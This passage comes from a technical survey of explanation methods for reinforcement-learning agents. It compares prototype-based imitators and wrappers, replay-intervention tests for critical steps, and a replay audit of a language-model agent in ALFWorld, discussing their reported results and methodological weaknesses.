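The evidence for jumping is 0.819 × 10 + 0.368 × 8 − 0.223 × 4 ≈ 10.2. For running it is −0.819 × 3 − 0.368 × 2 + 0.223 × 12 ≈ −0.5, so ProtoX predicts a jump. Most of the evidence comes from the pipe prototype, so a person would see that frame as the main reason for the prediction.

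Training adjusts the linear layer, the prototypes and the weights together. The loss rewards correct predictions, pulls each state towards a prototype of its own action and away from prototypes of other actions, and keeps every prototype close to some recorded state. Every 25 passes through the data, ProtoX moves each prototype onto the nearest recorded state, much as ProtoPNet moves its prototypes onto patches of photographs.

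Many prototypes correspond to the same frame. After training, ProtoX merges these duplicates and combines their weights, which leaves the evidence unchanged. In level 1-1 of *Super Mario Bros.*, this reduced 350 prototypes to 17.

### How often ProtoX agrees with the agent

Ragodos and colleagues measured fidelity on 10,000 new states per game. For comparison, they trained an ordinary image network without prototypes on the same recordings. They also measured accuracy at *flip points*, the steps where the agent's action differs from its previous one. The table gives percentages, except in the last column.

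| Game | ProtoX, all steps | Ordinary network, all steps | ProtoX, flip points | Ordinary network, flip points | Number of prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 95 | 95 | 84 | 80 | 33 |
| Seaquest | 96 | 98 | 87 | 99 | 42 |
| Mario, level 1-1 | 93 | 99 | 94 | 97 | 17 |
| Mario, level 8-3 | 95 | 99 | 89 | 99 | 12 |

Forcing the prediction through a few dozen prototypes lowers fidelity by an average of three percentage points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences, such as ProtoX's lead at flip points in Pong, may be due to chance.

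The flip points are a valuable addition because agents repeat the same action for long stretches of a game. If the action changes at only 5% of steps, a rule that always repeats the previous action has a fidelity of 95% but misses every change. ProtoX clearly does better than this rule. In Pong, though, its error rate rises from 5% over all steps to 16% at flip points, so the average overstates how well it predicts the agent's actions at the moments people are most likely to ask about.

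An imitator can have high average fidelity and still get a critical step wrong. Suppose it predicts every action in the 105-step key-to-door task correctly except the one that picks up the key. Its fidelity is 99%, but an agent that followed its predictions would never open the door.

*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) adds each action's advantage to the training of a simple imitator, so that actions with a large effect on the expected return should count for more. This restores the information about outcomes that plain imitation ignores. But it also makes it less clear what the imitator is a model of, because it may depart from the agent where the agent's own choice was poor.

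### A Mario agent that never jumps

Ragodos and colleagues also used ProtoX to diagnose a bad policy. They trained a Mario agent that never jumps and always dies at the first Goomba, a small walking enemy. They then trained a new ProtoX on this agent's episodes and examined the moment when Mario runs into the Goomba. The prototype most similar to that moment was a frame from the start of the level, where the path is clear and sprinting to the right makes sense.

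To find out why the two frames counted as similar, they covered the prototype one patch at a time and measured how much the similarity changed. Only the blue sky seemed to matter, so they concluded that the agent fails because it looks only at the sky. For a good agent, a separately trained ProtoX matched the same input to a frame in which Mario jumps, hits a brick and kills the Goomba, and the area around Mario mattered most.

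The map of important patches describes ProtoX's similarity measure rather than the agent's network, so it doesn't confirm the diagnosis by itself. Because the bad agent never jumps, ProtoX can predict its actions well without representing Goombas at all. An agent that saw everything perfectly but had its jump button disabled would produce similar recordings, and ProtoX might again mark the sky as important. To test the diagnosis, one would have to change the sky or remove the Goomba in the agent's own input and see whether its action probabilities change.

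The same problem affects "scenarios", which Ragodos and colleagues define as sets of states where the agent takes the same action for similar reasons. The training data contain the actions but not the reasons. Grouping pipes with holes is plausible because people know that both are obstacles, but the algorithm could equally group two jumps made for unrelated reasons.

An accurate prototype doesn't always show why the agent acted. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, the trained agent had learned to fire at enemies before they entered the screen, so some of ProtoX's prototypes show a submarine firing with no enemy in view. Ragodos and colleagues acknowledge that a person needs to know the game to understand these frames.

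### PW-Net puts the prototypes into the decision

With ProtoX, the agent acts in the same way whether or not the explanation exists. Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, wanted an agent that has to use prototypes to reach its decision. Their Prototype-Wrapper Network, or PW-Net, chooses an action as follows:

1. The trained agent's network, without its last layer, encodes the state as a vector z.
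2. For each prototype, a small network of its own projects z to another vector.
3. PW-Net compares this vector with the prototype, which is a state chosen by a person and passed through the same networks. It uses ProtoPNet's similarity formula, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)).
4. A weighted sum of the similarities gives the action. People set these weights by hand.

Training changes only the projection networks, which learn to reproduce the original agent's actions. In the CarRacing game, where the agent sees a track from above and controls steering, gas and brake, the chosen concepts were "right turn", "left turn", "accelerate" and "brake". The project's description, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, gives the example of a state most similar to the prototypes for turning left and accelerating, so the car does both.

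Suppose the squared distance is 0.5 to the right-turn prototype and 4 to the left-turn prototype, with weights of 1 and −1. Ignoring the tiny ε, the similarities are log(1.5/0.5) ≈ 1.10 and log(5/4) ≈ 0.22, so their weighted sum is about 0.88. The hyperbolic tangent, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, turns this into about 0.70, a fairly strong turn to the right.

Kenny and colleagues report that PW-Net performs no worse than the original agents, but a similar wrapper did not always match its agent. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems*, Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2023) built a wrapper for an agent that trades electricity from a solar plant with a battery and a hydrogen store. They used common sense to design four prototypical states. In one, the price is high, the sun is weak and the battery is full, so the obvious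 action is to sell. With both kinds of storage and realistic costs, the wrapper earned a reward of 7.43, compared with 12.42 for the original agent. In three simpler versions of the task, the wrapper came close to the original agent's reward or slightly exceeded it.

The 40% loss in the hardest version suggests that four intuitive situations were not enough to express what the agent had learned. It also shows a risk of choosing prototypes by hand. These prototypes represent what people consider sensible, and the projection networks learn to fit the agent's actions to them as well as possible, so an operator may read "sell because the price is high" even if the agent was following a different pattern that usually leads to the same sale.

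### Learning the prototypes instead of choosing them

Choosing prototypes by hand also takes time and requires states that a person can interpret, so in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco let the network learn them. Their Shared-PW-Net has a pool of prototypes and gives each action a fixed number of slots. Each slot starts as a mixture of prototypes, which training gradually narrows to one. A penalty discourages filling two slots of the same action with the same prototype, but different actions may share one.

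For each action, Borzillo and colleagues group the states in which the original agent takes it and use the centres of the groups as the initial prototypes. Later in training, they repeatedly replace each prototype with the encoding of the nearest recorded state. They also learn the weights that connect prototypes to actions.

In one CarRacing model with six prototypes, the steering action used two prototypes of right turns and one of a left turn. Braking used the same two right turns and one other prototype. Sharing prototypes between actions shortens the list, but a shared prototype no longer stands for a single action. A person who sees a right-hand bend has to check the weights to find out whether the car will turn, brake or do both.

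Simply making PW-Net's prototypes and weights trainable worked badly. Borzillo and colleagues tried two such variants, PW-Net* and PW-Net**. PW-Net* replaces the prototypes with recorded states only at the end of training, while PW-Net** does so throughout. In the table, squared error measures how far the actions in CarRacing were from the original agent's, and agreement is the share of actions in Pong that were identical to the original agent's.

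| Agent | CarRacing reward | CarRacing squared error | Pong reward | Pong agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 218.4 | – | 11.9 | – |
| PW-Net | 218.6 | 0.06 | 10.7 | 88.9% |
| Shared-PW-Net | 219.4 | 0.44 | 13.0 | 88.1% |
| PW-Net* | 112.1 | 343.80 | 8.9 | 84.8% |
| PW-Net** | 112.0 | 2.88 | 10.0 | 81.7% |

Shared-PW-Net matched the original agents' rewards without anyone selecting the prototypes, but Borzillo and colleagues still had to search for numbers of prototypes and slots that worked well.

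### Principal Prototype Analysis

Vamshi and Yang blame the weak results of learned prototypes on learning them at the same time as the task. Their method, Principal Prototype Analysis, first selects the prototypes and then trains an ordinary PW-Net with them.

To select the prototypes, a small network maps the agent's encoded states to vectors of 50 numbers. One part of its loss pulls states in which the agent takes the same action toward a common vector and pushes other states away from it. The other part preserves the shape of the data. It rests on the assumption that the encoded states lie on a curved surface, or *manifold*, that is nearly flat in any small neighbourhood, and it makes distances between states reflect whether they lie on the same flat piece. Vamshi and Yang consider the shape important partly because a plain average could fall in an empty region between two groups of states.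 The recorded state nearest to each action's common vector then becomes the prototype for that action.

Actions such as forces have no natural classes, so the method labels each state by the control with the largest absolute value. For CarRacing, it first separates left steering from right steering. In HumanoidStandup, a simulated body gets up using 17 controls. Ignoring the sign there apparently puts opposite forces on the same joint into one class, and a single prototype can illustrate only one of them.

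The table compares average rewards:

| Task | Original agent | PW-Net | Principal Prototype Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing | 219.56 | 220.72 | 220.91 |
| Pong | 12.07 | 10.72 | 14.96 |
| BipedalWalker | 312.32 | 308.27 | 312.10 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.75 | 216.38 | 218.01 |
| Acrobot | −85.54 | −84.67 | −83.12 |
| HumanoidStandup | 74,931 | 74,980 | 75,113 |

Automatic selection did at least as well as PW-Net in all six tasks and roughly matched or exceeded the original agents. However, people chose PW-Net's prototypes only in CarRacing and Pong. In the other four tasks, simple rules supplied them, such as taking the average state for each action. The comparison therefore shows that people are not needed to maintain the reward, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm chooses better examples than people would.

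The choice of prototypes affects performance. With the centres of ordinary clusters as prototypes, the reward fell to −1.56 in CarRacing and −19.47 in Pong. A variant with jointly learned prototypes, called PW-Net*, scored −10.23 in CarRacing, far below the 112 that Borzillo and colleagues reported for a variant of the same name. Results for learned prototypes evidently depend heavily on training details.

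Using one prototype per action keeps an explanation short, but it hides the different situations in which an agent takes that action. When Vamshi and Yang allowed more prototypes, the reward in BipedalWalker rose and then levelled off. In Pong, it rose and then fell, which they attribute to noise in the image encoding. Neither result shows how many prototypes a person would need to understand the agent.

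### Prototypes of longer stretches

A single frame can't show whether a car has just entered a bend or is about to leave it. *Scenario-Guided Temporal Prototypes in Reinforcement Learning* (Dobravec and Žabkar, 2026) therefore uses stretches of behaviour as prototypes. The method cuts the agent's episodes into overlapping windows, groups similar ones and takes the real window nearest to each group's centre as a prototype. A wrapper then compares the most recent steps with these prototypes and combines the similarities into an action.

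The CarRacing experiment used 100-step windows and ended up with two prototypes, driving straight and turning left. The typical error was about 4.5% of the full range for steering and 9% for gas and brake.

The other task was to keep the voltage within limits in a simulation of a real Slovenian electricity network, in which the agent controls the solar panels and batteries of seven customers. Each window covers one day in 15-minute steps. The three prototypes were a day with low demand, a typical variable day, and a day with strong sunshine and high voltages. Experts at the network operator found that these matched their own idea of how the network behaves.

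Over 20 episodes, the method earned an average reward of 211.5, compared with 221.8 for the original agent and 220.7 for PW-Net. Dobravec and Žabkar list these rewards under voltage control, but the values are so close to the CarRacing scores in other studies that the label may be a mistake. Either way, the longer prototypes lowered the reward by about 5%.

A more serious drawback of grouping by frequency is that it misses critical states that are rare. Dobravec and Žabkar acknowledge this limitation of their method and leave it to future work. In the key-to-door task, their method would probably choose several stretches of waiting, since the agent spends most of its time waiting. ConSpec, by contrast, can learn a prototype for a step that occurs only once per successful episode.

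### Equal rewards do not mean equal choices

Most wrapper studies emphasise reward, which matters to someone who wants to use the wrapped agent but is a poor measure of whether the wrapper acts like the original. In Borzillo and colleagues' Pong experiment, Shared-PW-Net earned more reward than PW-Net although it agreed with the original slightly less often. In CarRacing, PW-Net* and PW-Net** earned the same reward although their squared errors differed by a factor of more than 100.

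Xiong and colleagues report a similar case in the version with only hydrogen storage. A wrapper with clustered prototypes earned 9.38 on average, more than the original agent's 7.66, but had a squared error of 8.44. The wrapper with designed prototypes earned 7.48 with an error of only 0.13. The clustered version's rewards varied widely between runs, so it may not be better, but it clearly imitated the agent much less accurately.

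Some differences between two agents' actions don't affect the reward. Pong offers six button combinations but only three paddle movements, so two agents can press different buttons and move the paddle the same way. Small differences in steering may also cancel out. But Principal Prototype Analysis scores 14.96 in Pong and the original agent scores 12.07. With a difference this large, the wrapped agent must be making some different choices that affect the reward.

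Vamshi and Yang see this as an advantage and argue that a wrapper need not mimic the original agent completely. That is reasonable if the wrapped agent replaces the original, because the prototypes then belong to the agent in use. If the original stays in use, the wrapper only imitates it, and any improvement in the wrapper's score is a sign that it describes a somewhat different agent. Vamshi and Yang report rewards but not fidelity, so their results support using the wrapped agent as a replacement much better than using it to explain the original.

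### Identical behaviour for different reasons

Even perfect fidelity would not show which explanation is right. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks to imitate the same optimal policy for a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. All the networks learned from the same data and differed only in their random starting points.

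Comparing a sample of episodes could miss rare differences, so Gross and colleagues used a program that follows each policy through every state it can reach and records all possible transitions. The results were identical for 82 of the 100 networks, so these 82 policies would agree completely on any test within this task.

Gross and colleagues then ranked the ten input features by how strongly a small change in each affected a network's output. The rankings differed. Some networks were more sensitive to the fuel level than to the taxi's horizontal position, and in others it was the reverse. Many of these differences are modest, and such rankings are only one rough way to look inside a network. What happened when the task changed is stronger evidence. Five of the policies, all perfect at five jobs, had the following chances of completing a longer shift:

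| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

The policies must have differed internally, but those differences did not affect their choices on the original task. If one of the five were the agent and another its explanatory model, the model would have 100% fidelity on that task and still fail to predict the agent's choices on a seven-job shift.

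Ragodos and colleagues collected their test states from the agent's own play, so ProtoX's 93 to 96% fidelity applies to situations the agent normally reaches. A good explanation of the policy needs high fidelity in those situations, because a model that mispredicts the agent's choices can hardly explain them. But high fidelity is not enough, because an imitator may rely on a different feature that happens to go with the same action.

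### What the encoder leaves unexplained

Wrappers avoid part of this problem because their similarities to prototypes produce the action. But in PW-Net, the original agent's encoder turns thousands of pixels into z before any comparison with a prototype, so the comparison cannot reveal which features of the image the encoder used.

The explanation could even become circular. The original agent computes its action from z with a single linear layer, so the decision can already be computed as a weighted sum of z's components. A projection network could learn to extract little more than the original agent's tendency to steer left, and compare it with the same number for the left-turn prototype. The two states would then count as similar mainly because the agent steers left in both, but a person would see two pictures of bends and assume that the bend was the reason.

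The published rewards don't show whether trained wrappers do this. Comparing states in which the agent steers left for different reasons, such as following a bend and recovering from a skid, could show it. If the prototype of a bend matched both equally well, it would represent the action rather than the situation. Principal Prototype Analysis is particularly at risk of this because its selection step groups states by action.

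Images that are close together for a network need not look alike to a person, and vice versa. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that specially crafted noise, or even traces of JPEG compression, could mislead ProtoPNet's comparisons. The study did not test agents, but PW-Net uses the same similarity formula on top of an encoder that was not trained to match human judgement. ProtoX's pre-training on visual similarity is meant to narrow this gap, but it changes ProtoX's encoder, not the agent's.

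### A change of action need not be a critical step

Accuracy at flip points, where the policy changes actions, is the measurement in these studies that comes closest to the idea of a critical step. Ragodos and colleagues reason that a change of action is worth explaining because consecutive frames hardly differ. A flip point suggests that something in the input, perhaps a pipe coming into range, made the policy change actions.

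A change of action doesn't always affect whether the agent succeeds. An agent that wanders around the waiting room changes direction constantly, and none of these changes affects whether the door will open. A policy that rates two actions almost equally may also switch between them from frame to frame without consequence. Even when Mario has to jump over a pipe, he may clear it just as well by jumping a few frames earlier or later, so his success need not depend on the exact frame at which the action changes.

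Critical steps can also occur without a change of action. If the key lies three cells to the right, the agent presses "right" three times and picks up the key on the third. ConSpec's prototype would match the moment when the key disappears, but the flip point is two steps earlier, when the agent first presses "right". An imitator could predict all three moves correctly from a prototype that shows only empty floor.

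## Intervention studies: does changing a critical step change the outcome?

A *replay intervention* tests whether a step is critical by changing the action taken there. The experimenter restores a recorded episode to that step, changes the action and lets the policy continue. If the step was critical, the agent should now succeed less often. This test is more direct than imitation or prototype matching, because an imitator can predict every move towards the key even if the key doesn't matter, and a success prototype can match something that happens in every success but isn't necessary for it.

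A drop in success after changing a step is weak evidence that the step is critical, because almost any interference can make an agent do worse. A walking robot, for example, may fall over whenever it takes a random action. Changing a critical step should affect the outcome more than changing other steps, so the natural comparison is to make the same change at a randomly chosen step. In the key-to-door task, making the agent turn away from the key for good should make it fail, while a random move in the waiting room should have no effect.

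### EDGE finds steps that predict the result

In 2021, Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE*, looked for important steps by training a model to predict how an episode ends. EDGE needs only recordings of the states, the actions and the final reward. For each of three two-player games, they trained it on more than 20,000 episodes. It works as follows:

1. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, encodes each state and action as a vector. Another vector represents the whole episode.
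2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, turns each step t into a single number fₜ. It takes into account both how similar two steps are and how similar the episodes around them are.
3. A weighted sum of these numbers, w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T, predicts the final reward. If the game ends in a win or a loss, EDGE converts such sums into probabilities.
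4. The steps with the largest weights count as the most important.

In its standard form, EDGE uses the same weights for every episode, so it gives step 60 the same importance in all of them, whatever happens there. It therefore has no single weight for taking the key, whereas a ConSpec prototype can match the key at any step. Guo and colleagues suggest also looking for steps that correlate strongly with the important ones in a particular episode. A version that computed new weights for each episode scored slightly worse in their tests.

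In all three games, EDGE predicted the winner correctly from the recordings of over 99% of new episodes. This accuracy doesn't show that the steps it marks caused the result, because a by-product of success can predict the result as well as its cause can. In lost games of Pong, for example, EDGE marks the last few steps, when the paddle misses the ball. The game is lost at that moment, but the mistake may have been an earlier move in the wrong direction.

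Guo and colleagues therefore tested the steps by replay. They took the most important steps of an episode and kept the longest unbroken run among them. They replayed the recorded actions up to this run, replaced the actions in it with random ones, and let the policy finish the game. The fidelity score is

log(l / T) − log(|d| / d_max)

Here l is the length of the run, T the length of the episode, d the change in reward and d_max the largest possible change. A low score is good because it means a short run had a large effect. This score is different from the fidelity of an imitator. If random actions at 10 of 200 steps change the reward by half of the maximum, the score is log 0.05 − log 0.5 ≈ −2.3. If it takes 40 steps to produce the maximum change, the score is log 0.2 − log 1 ≈ −1.6.

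EDGE had the best scores in all three games. The comparison included RUDDER and several methods that read importance from a recurrent network, but no method that picks steps at random. This is a serious omission because the formula counts any change in reward as an effect, even one due to chance. Suppose a policy sometimes wins and sometimes loses from the same position, so that replaying a game unchanged alters the reward by a fifth of the maximum on average. A method that picks one irrelevant step out of 200 would then score log 0.005 − log 0.2 ≈ −3.7, which is better than both scores above.

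Guo and colleagues also tested whether the important steps carry over to new games. They found the 30 steps that EDGE most often marked as important in 2,000 won games, then forced the agent to act randomly at those steps in 500 new games. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 65.5 percentage points, compared with 30.3 for the next best method. In the other two games, it fell by 35.1 and 43.5 points, compared with 33.9 and 41.2 for the best alternative. The differences between methods in those two games could easily be due to chance.

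A much simpler rule also came close to EDGE in Pong. It picks the steps with the largest difference between the policy's highest and lowest action probabilities, and attacking 30 of these lowered the win rate by 62.3 points. EDGE's advantage was larger with only 10 steps, where its attack lowered the win rate by 61.9 points, compared with 50.3 for the simpler rule. Much of what EDGE found in this game was therefore already visible in the policy's action probabilities.

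Turning losses into wins proved much harder than turning wins into losses. Guo and colleagues replayed each lost game ten times with random actions at five important steps and stored the actions that led to a win. An agent that used these actions whenever it reached the same state again won only 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points more often. A bad action at a critical step can lose a game, but winning may also require good actions before and after that step.

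Another experiment changed what an agent saw. In the game You-Shall-Not-Pass, a runner has to get past a blocker. One blocker had learned to throw itself on the ground, which somehow made the runner fall too. Hiding the blocker from the runner at the steps EDGE marked raised the runner's win rate by 35.3 percentage points, compared with 25.4 when the best alternative method chose the steps. The sight of the blocker evidently affected the runner's actions. The experiment did not include hiding the blocker at random steps, which would have shown whether the choice of steps mattered.

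### StateMask and RICE randomise what doesn't matter

EDGE learns from recordings and intervenes only to check the result. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) makes intervention part of the method. It trains a second network, the *mask*, to decide at every step whether the agent follows its policy or takes a random action. The mask has to keep the agent's expected total reward as close as possible to its original value while randomising at least a given share of the steps, so it learns to randomise the steps where this affects the reward least. A state's importance is the probability that the mask lets the agent follow its policy there.

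In Pong, the mask can randomise the agent's actions while the ball flies towards the opponent, but not when it is about to reach the agent's own paddle. Across ten games, the masked agents' rewards differed from the original agents' by 5% on average and 15% at most. The method scores states rather than positions in time, so it can identify an important situation whenever it occurs. It also doesn't need access to the policy network's internals.

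StateMask had better fidelity scores than EDGE and two methods based on value estimates in all ten games. This is partly expected because the fidelity test randomises actions and measures the change in reward, which is also how the mask learns. The table shows how many percentage points the agent's win rate fell when it had to act randomly at the 10% of steps each method ranked highest. "Highest value" picks the states with the highest estimated value, and LazyMDP picks states where the best action is worth much more than the average one.

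| Game | EDGE | Highest value | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 63.0 | 0.4 | 36.2 | 84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 2.6 | 14.8 | 28.9 | 35.9 |
| Connect 4 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 22.6 | 35.4 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | 0.3 | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.9 |
| StarCraft II | 70.0 | 77.3 | 72.0 | 83.0 |

StateMask leads in every game, though only narrowly in Connect 4. The table again has no column for random steps, and in StarCraft II, changing the steps picked by any of the four methods did so much damage that changing random steps might have done a lot too. The results also depend on the set-up. EDGE lowered the win rate in You-Shall-Not-Pass by 2.6 points here, but by 29.3 points in its developers' own experiment with 20 steps, a tenth of the maximum episode length.

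Because the mask randomises many steps together, the importance of one step depends on what happens at the others. If either of two keys opens a door, the mask can randomise the agent's actions near either key as long as it preserves those near the other. One key then looks important and the other doesn't, though they are interchangeable. Cheng and colleagues also note that a helpful and a harmful step in the same episode can cancel out, so the mask may miss both.

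Their next method, *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), simplified the training by assuming that in every state, random actions do no better on average than the policy. A masked agent then can't earn more than the original, so the mask only has to maximise reward, with a small bonus for each step it randomises. This reduced training time by about 17%, with similar fidelity. The assumption fails for agents with systematic faults. For the Mario agent that never jumps, for example, a random action in front of the Goomba would be an improvement. In the earlier StateMask study, a mask that simply maximised reward gave less faithful explanations of poorly trained agents.

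RICE uses the important states to improve the agent. In a quarter to a half of the training episodes, the agent starts from the most important state of an earlier episode instead of the usual beginning, and it receives extra reward for exploring. Cheng and colleagues compared this with starting from random earlier states, a control missing from the tests of EDGE and StateMask. In a driving task, the reward rose from 10.3 to 17.0 with important states and to 11.7 with random ones. In a network-defence task, it rose from −23.6 to −20.0 with important states but fell to −25.9 with random ones. In three tasks with simulated bodies (Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah), the choice of states made a difference of less than 1%.

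This is good evidence that the mask can find useful places to practise, at least in some tasks. But a state can be critical without being a useful place to practise. As Cheng and colleagues note, an agent may already take the best action in a critical state, so it learns little by practising there. For example, an agent that has learned to pick up a key gains little from starting next to it, even though it still needs the key to open the door.

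### When every deviation makes things worse

*Know your Trajectory* (F, Jay and colleagues, 2025) uses a milder intervention to explain why the agent took one path and not another. The agent has to take one action other than the original, instead of acting randomly for a while, and then follows its policy again.

The method first ranks recorded episodes by the average importance of their steps. The importance of a state is the difference in value between the best and worst actions, multiplied by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal. In LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, the five highest-ranked episodes had an average reward of 207. When the ranking left out closeness to the goal, the top five averaged 117, and all of them reached the 1,000-step time limit.

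F and colleagues then took the best of the top-ranked episodes and forbade the original action at each of its states in turn. All the alternatives earned less in LunarLander and took longer in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed arm as fast as possible. When they chose the episode by the value difference alone, some deviations led to better results.

The experiment ran rollouts from every state of the episode, although the abstract describes them as rollouts from critical states. F and colleagues leave picking out a few critical states to future work. They found that the chosen path was hard to improve by changing a single action, but this doesn't distinguish one step from another. A one-step delay is enough to make an Acrobot episode longer, so changing the action can worsen the result even at an unimportant step. Finding the critical steps would require comparing how *much*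 worse the result became at each state.

### Why a changed outcome may not be due to the changed step

Agents based on language models usually choose actions partly at random, so the same agent starting from the same point can fail once and succeed the next time. This makes it easy to credit a change with a success that would have happened anyway.

*CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible for a failure if at least one of K corrections to it, followed by a rerun of all later steps, leads to success. If an agent would succeed in 10% of reruns even with the original action, the chance that at least one of five irrelevant corrections is followed by success is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. To check whether the corrections do better than chance, one also has to run the agent the same number of times from the original action.

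*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a related problem. The method returns to a step, draws a new action from the same policy and runs the agent forward from there, many times. Redrawing an early, irrelevant action also redraws every later decision. In the key-to-door task, an agent that happened to miss the key might take it when the episode runs again from the start, and the first move would then look important. Shah therefore attributes a failure to the *last* step at which a new draw still significantly changes the result.

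He also considers failures that need two mistakes. Suppose the agent fails only if it makes both, and each has a 30% chance of happening again when the agent redraws that decision. If the agent redraws one decision and keeps the other mistake, the chance of failure falls from 100% to 30%, so each step seems to account for 70 points. Redrawing both lowers it only to 9%, a total of 91 points. *Shapley values* divide this total by averaging each step's effect over the cases in which the other mistake stays and in which it doesn't:

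½ · [(1 − 0.3) + (0.3 − 0.09)] = 0.455

In a simulation with these probabilities, Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant one. Shah tested the method on small artificial examples with known answers. This is a sensible way to check the arithmetic, but it doesn't show how well the method works on real agents.

Dividing credit this way doesn't suit every purpose. If a task requires two keys, blocking the agent from taking either one causes complete failure. The two effects add up to 200%, but this isn't double counting if the aim is to find out what the task requires, because each key is indispensable. If either key is enough, blocking only one has no effect, so the experimenter also has to block both.

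### Zhang's replay audit

The largest study of this kind, *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026), examines how well such replays work on a real agent. It covers several scores meant to identify the important steps of a language-model agent. ConSpec is not among them, but the study shows what a convincing test of ConSpec's prototypes would have to include. Zhang ran the main replays in mid-September 2026.

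The agent is a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters that does household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Zhang took 43 recorded episodes, 30 of them failures, and selected four turns spread across each episode, 172 in total. At each selected turn, the agent either repeated its original action or took one of four alternatives, then continued with its usual policy. Zhang ran each of the five options 16 times, then repeated the procedure with new random numbers. The two sets of replays, or *banks*, contain 172 × 5 × 16 × 2 = 27,520 continuations.

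The effect of a turn is the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after the four alternatives. If replays measure this effect well, the two banks should agree. The table shows how closely they agreed when one bank used only some of its replays and the other used all 16.

| Replays per action | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
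| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 0.092 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 0.056 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, so a few turns with large effects can dominate it. The Spearman correlation compares only the rankings, so every turn counts equally. The replays evidently gave consistent sizes for the large effects but not a consistent order for the many small ones. With 16 replays, the effect was clearly different from zero at only 3 of the 172 turns.

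Agreement between the two banks was better within single episodes. Among pairs of turns from the same episode, 103 of the 150 pairs without a tie had the same order in both banks, but another 108 pairs were tied in at least one bank. Judging a step score against such replays may therefore mean comparing it largely with noise, unless the effects are large.

Zhang then tested whether the scores help to rescue the 30 failed episodes. One score is the policy's confidence in its action. Another, *hindsight credit*, measures how likely the action seems once the outcome is known. The third is the verdict of a larger language model. Each picked the turn with the lowest score among the four. For comparison, Zhang also picked one of the four turns at random. At every chosen turn, the agent switched to the alternative with the most successes in the first bank, and the second bank provided an independent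 measurement of how often this worked:

| How the turn was chosen | Success after the original action | Success after the alternative | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.75% | 6.88% | 3.13 |
| Lowest confidence | 1.67% | 10.21% | 8.54 |
| Lowest hindsight credit | 1.67% | 10.21% | 8.54 |
| Lowest verdict | 5.42% | 10.42% | 5.00 |

Changing the action at the turns with the lowest confidence raised success by 8.54 points (interval 0.6 to 20.6, corrected for the number of comparisons). The new action therefore worked better than repeating the old one at the same turn. This doesn't show that changing the action helps more at low-confidence turns than at others, because switching to the best of four tested alternatives might help at almost any turn.

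Comparing the success of the alternatives at different turns tests whether the choice of *turn* helped. Alternatives at the lowest-confidence turns succeeded in 49 of 480 continuations (10.21%), and those at random turns in 33 of 480 (6.88%), a difference of 3.33 percentage points. The interval for this difference runs from −2.1 to 13.3 points, so the choice of turn may have helped considerably, slightly or not at all. Hindsight credit gave the same result, but this is not independent confirmation because the two scores picked the same turn in 23 of the 30 episodes.

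A later analysis by Zhang divides the 8.54 points into three parts. Changing the action would have gained 3.75 points on average over all four turns. At the chosen turns, the alternatives did 2.34 points better than average and the original actions did 2.45 points worse. The last part matters for finding critical steps, because a turn is critical if the choice of action there makes a large difference. The 3.33-point comparison instead measures whether a score finds a good place to rescue an episode, so critical steps should be judged by comparing the gains. The gains at low-confidence and random turns differ by 8.54 − 3.13 = 5.41 points, but this comparison was not planned and has no interval.

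Zhang also repeated part of the experiment on the same 30 failures, this time choosing from all 1,324 suitable turns. In the original data, choosing the alternative by its earlier successes beat taking the first one listed by 7.5 points. In the repeat, the advantage was 0.8 points, with an interval that included zero. Several things had changed at once, so the reason for the drop is unclear. A short training experiment was also inconclusive. After six updates, a smaller model trained with hindsight information solved 70 of 128 tasks, and one trained without it solved 72.

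These results come from one model and one environment. Rescued episodes remained rare, which makes small effects hard to measure. If the true success rate is about 10%, the difference in success rate between 16 replays of one action and 64 replays of its alternatives has a standard error of about 8 points, so the effect at a single turn would have to be about 16 points to be distinguishable from noise.

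### A test for success prototypes

No published study appears to have run such an intervention on ConSpec's prototypes, though the studies above suggest how to do it. The tasks suit it because a simulator can restore any state, and the effect of missing a key should be far larger than the effects in ALFWorld.

Changing one action at the step with the highest match score would be a poor test. The score often peaks after the event, when the picture already shows that the key is gone. Even if the experimenter goes back further, an agent that has to step away from the key can simply return and take it a moment later. The replay therefore has to start before the event and keep it from happening for the rest of the episode. A suitable procedure would be:

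1. Freeze the policy and ConSpec's network, and collect new successful episodes that played no part in training.
2. For each prototype, find the step where the match score first exceeds 0.6, the level at which ConSpec starts to reward a match. Restore the episode to a few steps earlier.
3. Replay from there several times without changing anything, to measure how often the policy succeeds anyway.
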